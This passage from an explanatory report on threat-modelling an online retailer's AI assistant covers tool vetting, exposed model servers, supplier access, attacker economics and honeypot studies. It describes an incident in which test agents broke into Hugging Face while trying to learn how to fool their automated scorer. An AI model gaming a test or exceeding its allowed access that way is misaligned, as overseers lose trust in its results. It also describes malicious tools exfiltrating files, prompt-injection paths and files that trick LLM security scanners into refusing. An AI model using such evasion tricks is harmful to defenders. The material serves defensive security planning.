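Tool servers pose a similar problem. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model access to files, databases and online services. The model receives a description of each tool's purpose, but somebody else wrote the code, which may do more than the description states. A malicious file-summarising tool could produce correct summaries and also send copies of the files to its author.

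*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system for vetting tools before an agent uses them. The system compares each tool's description with what the tool does in a trial run, then applies fixed rules. It was tested on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions that kept the original descriptions and functions, and it judged 14 of the 16 correctly. The published scores imply that it caught six of the eight malicious tools and blocked none of the harmless ones.

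Examining the source code as well revealed more dangerous behaviour, but the system then blocked more of the harmless tools that had broad abilities. The experiment was small and the researchers built the malicious tools themselves, so the results are a poor guide to how many real malicious tools would get through. The results do show that a trial run can miss harmful code, for example if the code waits for a particular input. The owner of a remote tool server could also change the code after the check.

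A tool may be safe for one task and dangerous for another. A weather tool needs internet access, but that access could be used to leak data if the agent has just read a private file. In a separate test of 20 tasks, the system made the right decision every time when its rules accounted for the task and what other tools had done. Accuracy fell substantially without the rules that covered combinations of tools and whether each tool behaved as described. The retailer should therefore vet each new tool together with the ones it already has.

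### Counting model servers open to the internet

Besides running the model for free, a stranger who finds an open model server may gain access to connected tools or to a version of the model trained on private data.

A researcher can count these servers in four steps:

1. Scan internet addresses, or search an index such as Shodan or Censys, for signs of common model-server programs.
2. Send each address a harmless request, such as one for its list of models.
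3. Keep the addresses that answer without asking for a login.
4. Remove duplicates.

The number of open servers a researcher finds depends heavily on how long the scan lasts. Suppose 10,000 open servers are online at any time, and each day 200 of them disappear and 200 others appear at new addresses. A one-day scan finds 10,000. A scan over 30 days finds 10,000 + 29 × 200 = 15,800, and one over 300 days finds 69,800. Someone who compared the one-day total with the 300-day total might report a sevenfold increase, even though the number online at any time had not changed.

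A scan can also overcount exposed model servers. A home computer whose internet address changes can appear several times, a honeypot looks like a real server, and some servers list their models to anyone but require a password to run them. A count is therefore more useful if the researcher reports when the scan took place, how long it lasted and whether they confirmed that a stranger could run a model. Even then, readers can infer little about how many of the servers belong to companies or contain anything private.

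The retailer rents its model, so it should have no such servers. It can check for forgotten experiments by running the same test from outside its network on every address it owns.

### How much access to give a supplier

A company can reduce the damage from a supplier's compromise by limiting what the supplier's token can do, making the token expire sooner, giving each connection its own account, or not connecting the supplier at all.

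Suppose the retailer hires a firm to analyse its support chats, and the firm asks for access to the order system. The system lets each account read 2,000 customers' records an hour. Thieves steal the firm's tokens, and the retailer finds out three days later. All the figures are invented.

| Access given to the firm | Customers' records a thief could copy |
|---|---|
| All customers, no expiry | 40,000, in 20 hours |
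| Only the 3,000 customers with recent complaints | 3,000 |
| All customers, token expires after an hour | 2,000 |
| The same, but the thief also has the refresh token | 40,000 |
| All customers, through a separate account | 40,000 |
| No connection | 0 |

A token with narrower permissions is the most dependable of these limits on a live connection, because it works however long the theft goes unnoticed. A shorter lifetime can help just as much, but only if the thief cannot get a new token. In the Drift case, the thieves also had refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens. A thief who remained inside the firm's systems could also steal each new access token as it arrived.

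The retailer could also restrict the token, like the paid key, to known internet addresses. Restricting access to Salesloft's addresses would probably have stopped the Drift thieves, who connected through rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

A separate account makes the theft easier to see and stop, although it does not reduce the number of records in the table. If the firm shared the assistant's account, nobody could tell from the logs which of them had read a record, and cancelling the credential would shut down the assistant. LiteLLM's platform shows the danger of using a person's account. It needed permission only to propose changes to code, but its token gave it all the GitHub owner's powers and bypassed the extra login check that GitHub requires for sensitive actions.

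It is often practical to give a supplier no connection to the system. A firm that analyses chats, for example, may need only a weekly file of them with names and order numbers removed. The firm could still lose the file, but a thief could not use it to read anything else.

In May 2026, attackers poisoned the official package for using the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it had made a similar choice. It sends requests directly to Mistral's service and had never installed the package. The drawback is that LiteLLM's developers have to maintain the code for those requests themselves.

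### Connections missing from the inventory

A company can limit only the connections it knows about. Free tools don't appear in purchasing records, and a list of approved software leaves out anything staff connected without asking. Suppose a support manager at a retailer tries a free AI note-taker and clicks "Allow" when it asks to read the shared mailbox. The note-taker's owner now has a token that gives access to customers' complaints, and the retailer has no contract or invoice that would reveal this. The token may keep working after the manager stops using the tool.

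The retailer will find more of these connections if it starts from its own data. Email, customer-record and code-storage services usually let an administrator list the outside applications that hold tokens, and the retailer can compare these lists with its purchasing records. Larsen and colleagues also told Drift's customers to look up every connection in Drift's settings.

Suppose the purchasing records show 12 AI tools, the administrators' lists show 19, and 9 appear in both. The retailer knows of 12 + 19 − 9 = 22 tools. It can estimate the full number with a method that biologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping:

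12 × 19 / 9 ≈ 25

This suggests that about three tools are on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list makes a tool no more likely to be on the other. Officially approved tools are probably more likely to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher than 25.

Some tools would not appear on either list. An employee may paste customer records into a personal chatbot account, or copy the paid key into a script on a laptop. Web traffic logs can reveal the chatbot, and the model supplier's usage records may show requests from an unfamiliar address. The retailer can also replace the paid key, preferably at a quiet time of day, and see which programs stop working. Those programs were using copies of the old key, and the retailer can decide whether each should have its own.

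## Estimating who would attack and ranking the threats

The retailer's team now has a long list of things an attacker could do, and too little time and money to deal with all of them. To rank the threats, the team has to estimate who would bother to attack and how much the retailer would lose if an attack succeeded.

### What each kind of attacker wants

A useful profile of an attacker covers what they want and the money, time, skill and existing access they have. The table profiles potential attackers of the invented retailer.

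| Attacker | What they might want from the retailer | What they can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | The paid key, refunds, customers' records | A little on each of many targets |
| Competitors | Biased recommendations, an assistant that fails at busy times | Money, within the limits of what they dare risk in court |
| States | Perhaps the home address of a particular customer | Large teams, for years |
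| Insiders | Records to sell, refunds for friends, revenge | Little money, but they already have access |
| Ordinary users | A refund they are not owed, free use of the model | An evening and one customer account |
| Autonomous agents | Anything that helps them complete a task | Many cheap attempts |

Criminals look for things they can turn into money quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Victims may also pay to get a stolen asset back or keep it private, so criminals don't always need an outside buyer. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group that took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to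 publish both unless it was paid.

Competitors mostly want to copy what a company has built. Google (2026) reported in February that private companies worldwide frequently tried to extract its models, but that it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by the skilled, persistent groups that often work for states. Google can report only what it detects, and these groups are good at avoiding detection, so the lack of observed attacks is weak evidence that states were not trying. The retailer has no model to copy, so a rival would gain more from a recommendation that sends shoppers elsewhere.

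States can be patient. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, a suspected China-linked group had kept access to some research networks for more than a year. Google also suspects the group of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no commercial AI provider could monitor its prompts. The group targets academic, medical and military research institutions, which have little in common with an online shop. But some state-linked groups steal money. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes a North Korea-linked group that uses AI to support cryptocurrency theft, so a team should not rule out state attackers just because the team holds no secrets.

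Insiders can skip most of the steps in an attack because they already have access. A support worker at the retailer can read customers' chats and approve refunds above $50 without tricking the model. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) finds that malicious insiders increasingly take data out through cloud storage, using both their employer's accounts and their own.

Many ordinary users who misuse a system would not call themselves attackers. The people who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant knew what they were doing, but a customer who finds that a retailer's assistant refunds anyone who complains twice may tell some friends. Each customer gains very little, but if 1% of the retailer's 40,000 customers each got one undeserved $50 refund, the retailer would lose $20,000.

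Autonomous agents may want things that no human attacker would. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answer keys. They had already worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. But they wrongly expected the scorer to check whether they had found each answer in the intended way, so they were looking for a way to fool it.

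The retailer would have missed this case if it had only listed human motives such as money, secrets and revenge. To find similar cases, it can ask what in its systems might be useful to an agent with an innocent task. For example, a customer's shopping agent told to get the lowest price might discover that asking for a refund lowers the price.

### RAND's five levels of capability

Attackers with the same goal can differ enormously in capability. The US research organisation RAND set out a five-level scale of attack operations in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. Each level describes the most resources an operation could draw on.

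| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| 2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
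| 4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's support | A year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few highest priorities of the most capable states |

The levels apply to operations, so one group can appear at several. A skilled gang that tries a known flaw on every server it can find is working at level 2, but the same gang might also spend months on a level 3 operation against a single bank. RAND places insiders at level 3 because defending against them requires a similar investment to defending against a criminal syndicate, even though an employee acting alone has far less money.

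RAND's researchers interviewed 32 security and AI experts and listed 38 ways to attack a company that holds model weights. The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for attackers at each level. Eight methods received the lowest score for the first three levels and a higher one for level 4 or 5. A company that has decided to defend only against the first three levels can leave those eight until later.

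RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 methods of attack and matches each level of attacker with a level of protection. Experts consulted for the paper rated several methods as feasible even for an amateur, including using exposed credentials, exploiting badly configured systems, planting malicious software packages and deceiving staff. These methods succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so they matter as much to a shop as to an AI laboratory.

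Other work has concentrated on level 5, the top of the scale. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets out 43 specific controls for protecting against level 5. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from a US think tank, calls for a national programme to reach that level of protection. It also predicts that AI will strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

If that is right, the headcounts in RAND's definitions will become a less reliable guide. They date from 2024, and one person with a team of AI agents may now be able to do work that took several specialists then. SecurityWeek reports that AI already lets smaller groups work at a scale more typical of state-linked ones. A team that uses the levels should check what each budget can buy today.

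The retailer could reasonably plan for levels 1 and 2, and for insiders from level 3, because nobody would spend $1 million to steal customer records worth $20,000. But a criminal syndicate can spread its costs over hundreds of victims, as the Drift thieves did, so the retailer may still be attacked at level 3 through one of its suppliers.

### When an attempt pays

An attacker who wants money can decide whether to try by comparing the expected gain with the cost. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, brings in a gain G and costs C, it pays when:

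p × G > C

Suppose each attempt to steal a key like the retailer's has a 1% chance of success, and a stolen key would earn the thief $3,000 at the resale price in the earlier example. The expected gain is 0.01 × $3,000 = $30 per attempt.

| Type of attempt | Expected gain | Cost | Net gain | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | $30 | $200 | −$170 | 6.7% |
| Automated | $30 | $1 | $29 | 0.03% |

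The retailer's security and the value of the key are the same in both rows. Automation alone turns an attack that nobody would try into one worth repeating thousands of times. A small company that was safe because attacking it wasn't worth an attacker's time may therefore lose that protection.

The costs in the table are invented, but attackers have started to automate the work those costs represent. SiliconANGLE describes a case from Google's September 2026 threat report in which an attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents scanned for targets, collected credentials, fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. They compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

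A person still made the first break-in and set up the agents, and Google said in the same report that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. Google's position had changed by 16 November, when its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous groups of agents, and its title described this as crossing "a significant threshold". Google sells AI security products, so it has some interest in promoting that message, but the credential thefts are evidence that automation had greatly reduced the effort needed for at least the later steps.

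Neither report gives a cost per attempt. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, exploited publicly known software flaws for a few dollars each, less than it would cost to pay a person. An attacker can also run many attempts at once. For an example, $1 per automated attempt is therefore plausible, though the real cost would vary with the target.

Defenders can also lower an attacker's expected gain. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) models an attacker with a fixed budget and a long list of machines that look vulnerable, some of which are decoys. The attacker tries to break into as many real machines as possible before the money runs out, and every attempt on a decoy wastes some of it. If four out of five apparent targets were decoys, the thief's automated attempt would have a 0.2% chance of success instead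 of 1%, and its expected gain would fall from $30 to $6, which is still more than it costs. A careful manual attempt, which costs $200 and has a 10% chance of success without decoys, would no longer be profitable because its expected gain would fall from $300 to $60. Decoys therefore discourage expensive attacks more than cheap ones. They can also warn the defender that an attack is under way.

The test is harder to apply to attackers who are not after money, because a saboteur or a spy may put a high value on something nobody could sell. The cost can also be misleading because, as RAND points out, a new method of attack may be very expensive to develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. People with something to lose must also weigh the risk of being caught. An employee may need no money to copy the retailer's records, but could lose their job and face prosecution.

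### Ranking three threats

The retailer's team can compare three threats from its list: theft of the paid key, misuse of the refund tool and theft of customers' records. The figures below are invented. The chance of successfully stealing the key is higher than in the last example because the team has found old copies of it on developers' laptops.

The attacker's net gain per attempt is p × G − C:

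| Threat | Chance of success | Attacker's gain | Cost of an attempt | Net gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid key | 5% | $3,000 | $1 | $149 |
| Refunds | 2% | $10,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Customers' records | 0.5% | $20,000 | $80 | $20 |

The retailer's expected yearly loss is the number of attempts a year, times the chance of success, times the loss from each success:

| Threat | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss from each success | Expected yearly loss |
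|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid key | 10 | 5% | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Refunds | 5 | 2% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Customers' records | 2 | 0.5% | $400,000 | $4,000 |

The key is the best target for an attacker and the records are the worst, but theft of the records is the most serious threat to the retailer. The rankings differ because the attacker's gain doesn't have to equal the retailer's loss. A refund moves $10,000 from the retailer to the attacker, so the gain and the loss are the same. A thief could sell the records of 40,000 customers for 50 cents each, or $20,000 in total, but the retailer would have to inform every customer, deal with complaints and perhaps pay compensation. At $10 a customer, that would cost $400,000, or 20 times what the thief receives.

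The gap between the attacker's profit and the disruption can be much wider. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines AI agents that use the news to guide their share trading. In a simulation on past market data, one false news item led each agent to trade about $16,000 of shares, and writing and posting the item cost almost nothing. Someone who traded ahead of the agents might make only about $10 from each of them, and would need capital and access to a broker. With 100 agents reading the same news, the attacker could set off $1.6 million of trades for a profit of about $1,000. The victims would not necessarily lose money on every trade, since prices may move in their favour.

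The team can use the attacker's ranking to predict which attacks to expect and so what to monitor, and the retailer's ranking to decide where to spend money. A change in the first ranking can affect the second, because attackers try profitable attacks more often and more attempts raise the retailer's expected loss. If a new tool cut the cost of an attempt on the records from $80 to $1, the attacker's net gain would rise from $20 to $99, almost as much as for refunds. Attempts might then rise from 2 a year to 20, which would raise the retailer's expected loss from $4,000 to $40,000.

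The retailer's ranking is also sensitive to the team's guesses. If the team had guessed one attempt a year on the records instead of two, the expected loss from those attempts would be $2,000, and the key would rank first.

| Threat | Two attempts a year on records | One attempt a year on records |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' records | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Paid key | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Refunds | $1,000 | $1,000 |

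Nobody at the retailer could confidently say whether to expect one attempt or two, so the team should treat the records and the key as roughly equal. It can be somewhat more confident that refunds matter less, because attempts on refunds would have to triple before refunds mattered as much as the key.

An average also doesn't show how likely or how large each loss is. The key has about a 40% chance of being stolen at least once in a year, and each theft would cost $6,000. The records have about a 1% chance of being stolen, but the theft would cost $400,000. A large retailer could treat the two expected losses as comparable. If a loss of $400,000 would bankrupt the company, the records should rank first whichever estimate of the attempts is right.

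### When the probabilities are guesses

A sceptic could object that the exercise makes invented numbers look precise. The team has no record of attempts on a new assistant, and attackers change their methods in response to defences, so past rates may not hold. If there were between 1 and 10 attempts on the records a year, each with a 0.1% to 2% chance of success, the expected loss would be between $400 and $80,000, a 200-fold range that is too wide to support fine distinctions between threats.

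Even specialists do not have much better figures. RAND describes its feasibility scores as a rough average of expert opinion. Its experts largely agreed about less capable attackers but differed much more about states. Public records of attacks cannot settle the disagreement because they leave out attacks that nobody detected or disclosed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed believed the public never hears of most operations by the best-resourced states.

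The alternative is to assume, for every threat, that an attack will succeed and to limit the damage, which is David C's approach to prompt injection. The team then estimates how many records a thief could take instead of how likely a theft is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take a version of this approach when they recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people or machines hold a complete one. An intruder who gets into one part then learns less, however they got in.

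But the team cannot decide when to stop preparing for threats by looking at consequences alone. Almost any system has some imaginable failure that would ruin its owner, and a shop could not afford to prepare for all of them. RAND's framework sets out the protection an organisation would probably need against a given level of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that each organisation still has to weigh the cost of that protection against the value of what it is protecting.

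The two approaches work better together. The retailer can first look for losses it could not survive and limit those without estimating their probability. For everything else, rough estimates can separate a threat that might cost thousands a year from one that might cost a few dollars. The team should write a range for each estimate and note which guesses would change the ranking, as the number of attempts on the records did. Those guesses are the ones worth improving, for instance by counting suspicious requests in the logs.

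### Choosing a response

Once the team knows which threats matter, its main options are to remove the function the attack depends on, narrow a permission, cap the loss or detect misuse. The table applies each option to the theft of customers' records, on the assumption that a thief copies 2,000 records an hour, each lost record costs the retailer $10, and the number of attempts and their chance of success stay the same.

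| Response | Records lost in each theft | Loss from each theft | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40,000 | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Detect the theft and stop it after 5 hours | 10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Cap the assistant at 500 records a day, with a theft that lasts 2 days | 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| Let the assistant read only the signed-in customer's orders | 1 | $10 | 10 cents |
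| Remove the assistant's access to orders | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Removing access gives the best protection, but the assistant could no longer tell customers where their parcels are. If having staff answer those questions cost $60,000 a year, the retailer would spend far more than the expected loss of $4,000 a year. Narrowing the permission is almost as effective, and the assistant could still answer the questions. If this change took $5,000 of a developer's time, it would pay for itself in 15 months on the expected loss alone, and it would also remove the small chance of losing $400,000.

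The benefit of the narrower permission depends on which system enforces it. If the order system relied on the application to identify the signed-in customer, a thief who stole the application's login could name each customer in turn and copy everything. The order system should instead check proof of the customer's own login. A daily cap is still worth having in case that check is faulty.

Removing a function is the best choice when it has little value. The retailer's assistant reads product reviews, which give strangers a way to reach the refund tool. If the retailer found in its logs that customers hardly ever asked about reviews, it could disconnect the reviews and lose almost nothing. That would remove one of the two refund paths counted in the original map. Each internal policy note is worth checking in the same way.

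Refunds call for a different combination. Suppose the assistant issues 4,000 refunds a year, each of which would take staff three minutes to handle. Removing the refund tool would add 200 hours of work a year, costing $5,000 at $25 an hour, to avoid an expected loss of $1,000. The retailer should keep the tool and allow refunds only on the signed-in customer's own orders. Customers who invent complaints about things they bought would still be authorized to use the tool, so only a cap, such as one automatic refund per customer each month, can limit what they take.

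A cap or a faster response can also make an attack unprofitable. If an attempt costs $80 and has a 0.5% chance of success, a thief needs to gain at least $16,000 from a success to break even, or 32,000 records at 50 cents each. With a cap of 500 records a day and a response after two days, the thief would get only 1,000. If automation cut the cost of an attempt to $1, the thief would need only 400 records to break even, so the attack would be profitable again. Even then, the cap would still limit the retailer's loss to $10,000 per successful attack.

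Detection is the least dependable of the four because it helps only if the defender acts faster than the thief. If the thief could copy all 40,000 records in an hour, an alarm that staff answered after five hours would protect none of them. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, predicts that criminals will favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". To respond faster, the retailer can have software suspend the assistant's account when requests rise sharply, though a false alarm would then interrupt the service for customers.

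Attackers may also deceive detection systems. In the six-hour campaign, the agents' traffic came from the victim's own internet addresses, so it looked legitimate. SiliconANGLE also reports that some malicious programs contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that a security scanner built on a language model would refuse to read the file and miss the harmful code below. Google recommends that security teams with AI agents first set fixed rules that every request must pass, then add models that look for attacks as a second layer. This order makes sense because fixed rules don't depend on recognising an attack.

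Unlike the other responses, detection can still reveal attacks nobody planned for. A team that never expected an agent to look for clues about its own test could still notice thousands of strange requests. The retailer should therefore keep some monitoring even where its limits seem strong.

The team should recalculate after each change. Once the assistant can read only the signed-in customer's orders, the records fall to the bottom of the retailer's ranking and the key moves to the top, at $3,000 a year. The retailer might then spend its next few hundred dollars on restricting the key to its own servers. Attackers who are blocked on one route may try another, so the estimated number of attempts on refunds may need to rise. Eventually the cheapest remaining measure will cost more than it is likely to save. If the retailer could survive the remaining losses, it can accept them, and should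 record who made that decision and what would change it.

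## Checking the threat model against observed attacks and standards

The retailer's ranking depends on guesses about how many attempts to expect in a year, so the team needs to check those guesses against what attackers do. Three kinds of outside evidence can help.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | What strangers try on a system they find | What they would do after a success, or whether they would choose this company |
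| Incident reports | That an attack worked on a real victim | How often it fails, or how many victims said nothing |
| Red-team exercises | Whether an attack works on this system | Whether anyone outside will try it |

The team can also check its forecasts against its own logs, but a year with no logged attempts is stronger evidence against some forecasts than others. The table shows the chance that the team would see no attempts in a year if its forecast were right, assuming attempts arrive independently.

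| Threat | Forecast attempts a year | Chance of seeing none | Chance if the team notices only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid key | 10 | Under 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Refunds | 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Customers' records | 2 | 14% | 37% |

A year without an attempt on the key would be a strong reason to lower that forecast, but the same result for the records would mean very little, even though an attack on them could cause the largest loss.

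### The Ollure study

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) is the most detailed decoy study of 2026. It concerns Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computers, which has no login by default. The search engine Shodan lists nearly 20,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers. Other researchers counted 152,137 over 362 days, which illustrates how a longer scan produces a larger total.

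The researchers wrote a decoy called Ollure, which replies as an Ollama server would but has no model behind it. A simple version sends fixed replies. A fuller version keeps track of what each visitor has done and can answer easy requests, such as a sum or an instruction to repeat a word. Both wait before replying, because an instant answer would reveal that they are decoys. The team ran one copy of each version in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network, from 29 June to 20 September 2026.

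In 84 days, the four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What the visitor requested | Interactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| A change to the models on the server | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Nearly four-fifths of the interactions therefore only checked what was there. Many of the rest were also tests. More than half of the prompts were arithmetic questions, such as seven times eight, which a visitor can use to check that a model is really running. More than half of the requests to download a model gave a made-up name, probably to see whether the server would accept the command.

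The remaining requests give a better idea of what visitors wanted.

| Aim | What the decoys recorded |
|---|---|
| Free inference | 9,621 prompts for models that Ollama runs through a cloud service, as well as many for models on the server itself |
| Models with refusals removed | 501 download requests and 165 prompts |
| Credentials | 55 download requests that gave the location of a private file, such as one holding cloud credentials, in place of a model's name |
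| Cryptocurrency mining | Code in the settings of new models, meant to install a mining program |
| Altered models | 29 attempts to create a model under an official model's name, and 27 requests containing a plea for Bitcoin donations |

Some visitors also wanted to spread a message. Five requests set up a character called Drakonchik with instructions to charm users and recruit students for a supposed research institute. Another 172 prompts told the model to pretend to be one of two more capable models. A reseller might pass off a cheap model as an expensive one this way, but the study doesn't establish the purpose.

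Only 19 prompts, about one in 2,900, asked for harmful content that safety training teaches a model to refuse, such as instructions for making methamphetamine. Elzer and colleagues call the number remarkably low given the interest in models without refusals. The decoys' design may partly explain it, since a visitor who tested the server and got a fixed reply had no reason to continue. The figure is therefore weak evidence about what criminals do with a working model.

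These totals also depend heavily on a few busy addresses. One address sent 63,690 requests, about 22% of all interactions, and the typical address sent two or three requests to a decoy. The simple decoys received more than twice as many requests as the fuller ones, but from slightly fewer addresses (1,799 against 1,859). Counting addresses gives a steadier measure of interest, although one person can use many addresses. About 36% of addresses tried the main command for running a model, and under 2% tried to download one.

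HIVE-AI, a decoy system by Yáñez and Tobón, imitated five AI services at a single site. In 20 days it recorded 16,682 requests (834 a day) from 1,229 addresses. The four Ollure decoys averaged 866 a day each, but the match is probably a coincidence, because they ranged from 244 to 1,859. HIVE-AI's designers mainly wanted to analyse attacks with a language model without letting hostile text in the records mislead it. The retailer would face the same problem if it used a model to summarise its logs.

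### What the decoys could not show

The Ollure decoys had no real credentials, private files, users or connected systems, so a visitor who requested a cloud credential never received one that worked. Elzer and colleagues saw no movement into other systems because their design made it impossible. The Drift thieves did most of their damage by moving into other systems. A team that based its threat model on the decoys alone would omit the stage at which the Drift theft became serious.

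The study also recorded no indirect prompt injection and no use of the server to attack others. Neither result is reassuring, because the decoys had no documents for a model to read and no model to help with an attack.

Other decoys have recorded more of what attackers do next. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes several groups using exposed servers as free, anonymous computing power for their own AI work. In another case, an attacker using OpenAI's coding agent accidentally sent a live session through one of Zenity's decoys. The session revealed a program that was searching the internet for LiteLLM gateways.

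Scanning does not prove hostile intent. Shodan, Censys and academic researchers contact servers they have no plan to harm, and their requests can look much like an attacker's first step. Even attempts to exploit a flaw can be ambiguous. One visitor, connecting through a Russian internet provider, tried a long series of known flaws, but some of the files it named included the word "canary", a common label for a harmless test marker. Other visitors used interactsh, a free tool for checking whether a server can be made to contact an outside address. Either a thief or a researcher hoping for a bug bounty could have sent these requests.

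The retailer can get clearer evidence from decoys inside its own system. It could add a fictional customer to the order records, with an email address that appears nowhere else, and store a fake key beside the real one. Internet scanners would never see either, so an email to that address or an attempt to use that key would mean that somebody had taken data or a staff member had made a mistake, and both are worth investigating.

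### Incident reports and reporting bias

Much of the public evidence about attacks on AI comes from companies that sell protection against them. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026), by the security company GreyNoise, counts 91,403 "attack sessions" on the company's own Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. It describes two campaigns among them as systematic mapping of AI systems, which Elzer and colleagues would call reconnaissance. The Ollure team could have reported 290,887 attacks if it had used the word as broadly as GreyNoise does.

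This doesn't make vendors' data false, and nobody else has as many sensors or customers to learn from. University researchers have an incentive too, because a decoy that attracted no attackers would be hard to publish. The larger problem is that vendors look for attacks in the places their products protect. A company that protects AI servers puts its decoys where AI servers would be, so its reports, like Pillar's on Operation Bizarre Bazaar, will cover open servers at length but not a support worker who gives refunds to friends.

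Victims add another bias, because they can report only what they notice. Suppose thieves steal 100 companies' AI keys and quietly copy 100 other companies' customer records. The bill alerts 80 of the first group, but only 10 of the second group ever find out. If one in five of the companies that notice makes the theft public:

- The public hears of 80 × 0.2 = 16 key thefts.
- The public hears of 10 × 0.2 = 2 record thefts.

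Counting the reports would make key theft look eight times as common, when the two were equally common. A better system for sharing reports would help, but it could not reveal thefts that nobody noticed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and evidence collection as areas for future work, so these gaps will probably last for some time.

Incident reports are therefore better grounds for adding a threat to the list than for removing one. Marshall and colleagues advise teams to collect news of attacks on similar products and work out how each attack would affect their own. For the Instagram account takeovers, the retailer would record that its assistant cannot change a customer's email address, and which setting prevents this. If the prompt were the only thing forbidding the change, the threat would belong on the list.

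### What a red-team exercise adds

Decoys and incident reports concern other people's systems. To find out whether an attack would work on its own system, the retailer could make a test copy of the shop, give testers an ordinary customer's account, and ask them to try to obtain a fictional customer's order or an undeserved refund.

If the testers succeed, the team knows that the attack is possible and that it should deal with it. Failure shows only that these testers couldn't do it in the time they had. Either way, the results can replace some of the guesses in the ranking. If the testers needed two days to get a refund, the team has a better estimate of how much work a manual attempt takes. If nobody at the retailer noticed during those two days, the team also has a better estimate of how long a real theft would last. But the exercise can't improve the forecast of how many people will try,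 since the testers attacked only because the retailer paid them.

Testers who have read the threat model are likely to test what is in it. The retailer should ask them to list promising attacks before they read it, and then compare their list with the team's. Anything only on the testers' list is a threat the team missed or wrongly dismissed.

### Three sources for a reviewer's checklist

The most formal criteria for judging whether another team's threat modeling was sound come from ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles that run from a system's design to its disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

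The standard assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. The retailer would be all three, because it built the application, runs it and controls who can read the order records. It could not leave these duties to its model supplier. Four of the requirements are especially useful to a reviewer:

- Keep an inventory of assets that includes the connections between them.
- Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that its functions need.
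- Repeat the threat modelling whenever somebody adds or changes a setting.
- Manage the risk from functions that a model offers but the system doesn't use, such as image input in a service that handles only text.

A company could meet the ETSI standard and still be badly exposed, because the standard lets operators choose their controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk. Its threat modelling requirement also gives poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as its examples of AI attacks. These matter much less to the retailer than prompt injection, which the standard names in the introduction but not in that requirement.

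Microsoft has two sets of review questions. Marshall and colleagues wrote the older set in 2019, before assistants could use tools, so many of the questions concern training data. Two still suit almost any system: how would the team know if somebody had tampered with its data, and could it promptly revoke a partner's access? The newer set, in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, covers who the adversary is, what they want and how the system could help them. It also tells teams to map the system as it really operates and to list actions the system must never take.

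The retailer ranked risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft objects to this method and prefers to set priorities by impact alone, using likelihood only to choose the response, because even rare failures happen often in a large service. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions would happen 2,000 times a day in a service with two billion daily interactions. The retailer, with 2,000 chats a day, would see it about once in 500 days, so multiplying is less misleading for a small company's accidents. Multiplying is riskier for attacks, because an attacker can repeat a rare failure on purpose. The retailer's rule of first limiting any loss it could not survive addresses the most serious part of Microsoft's objection.

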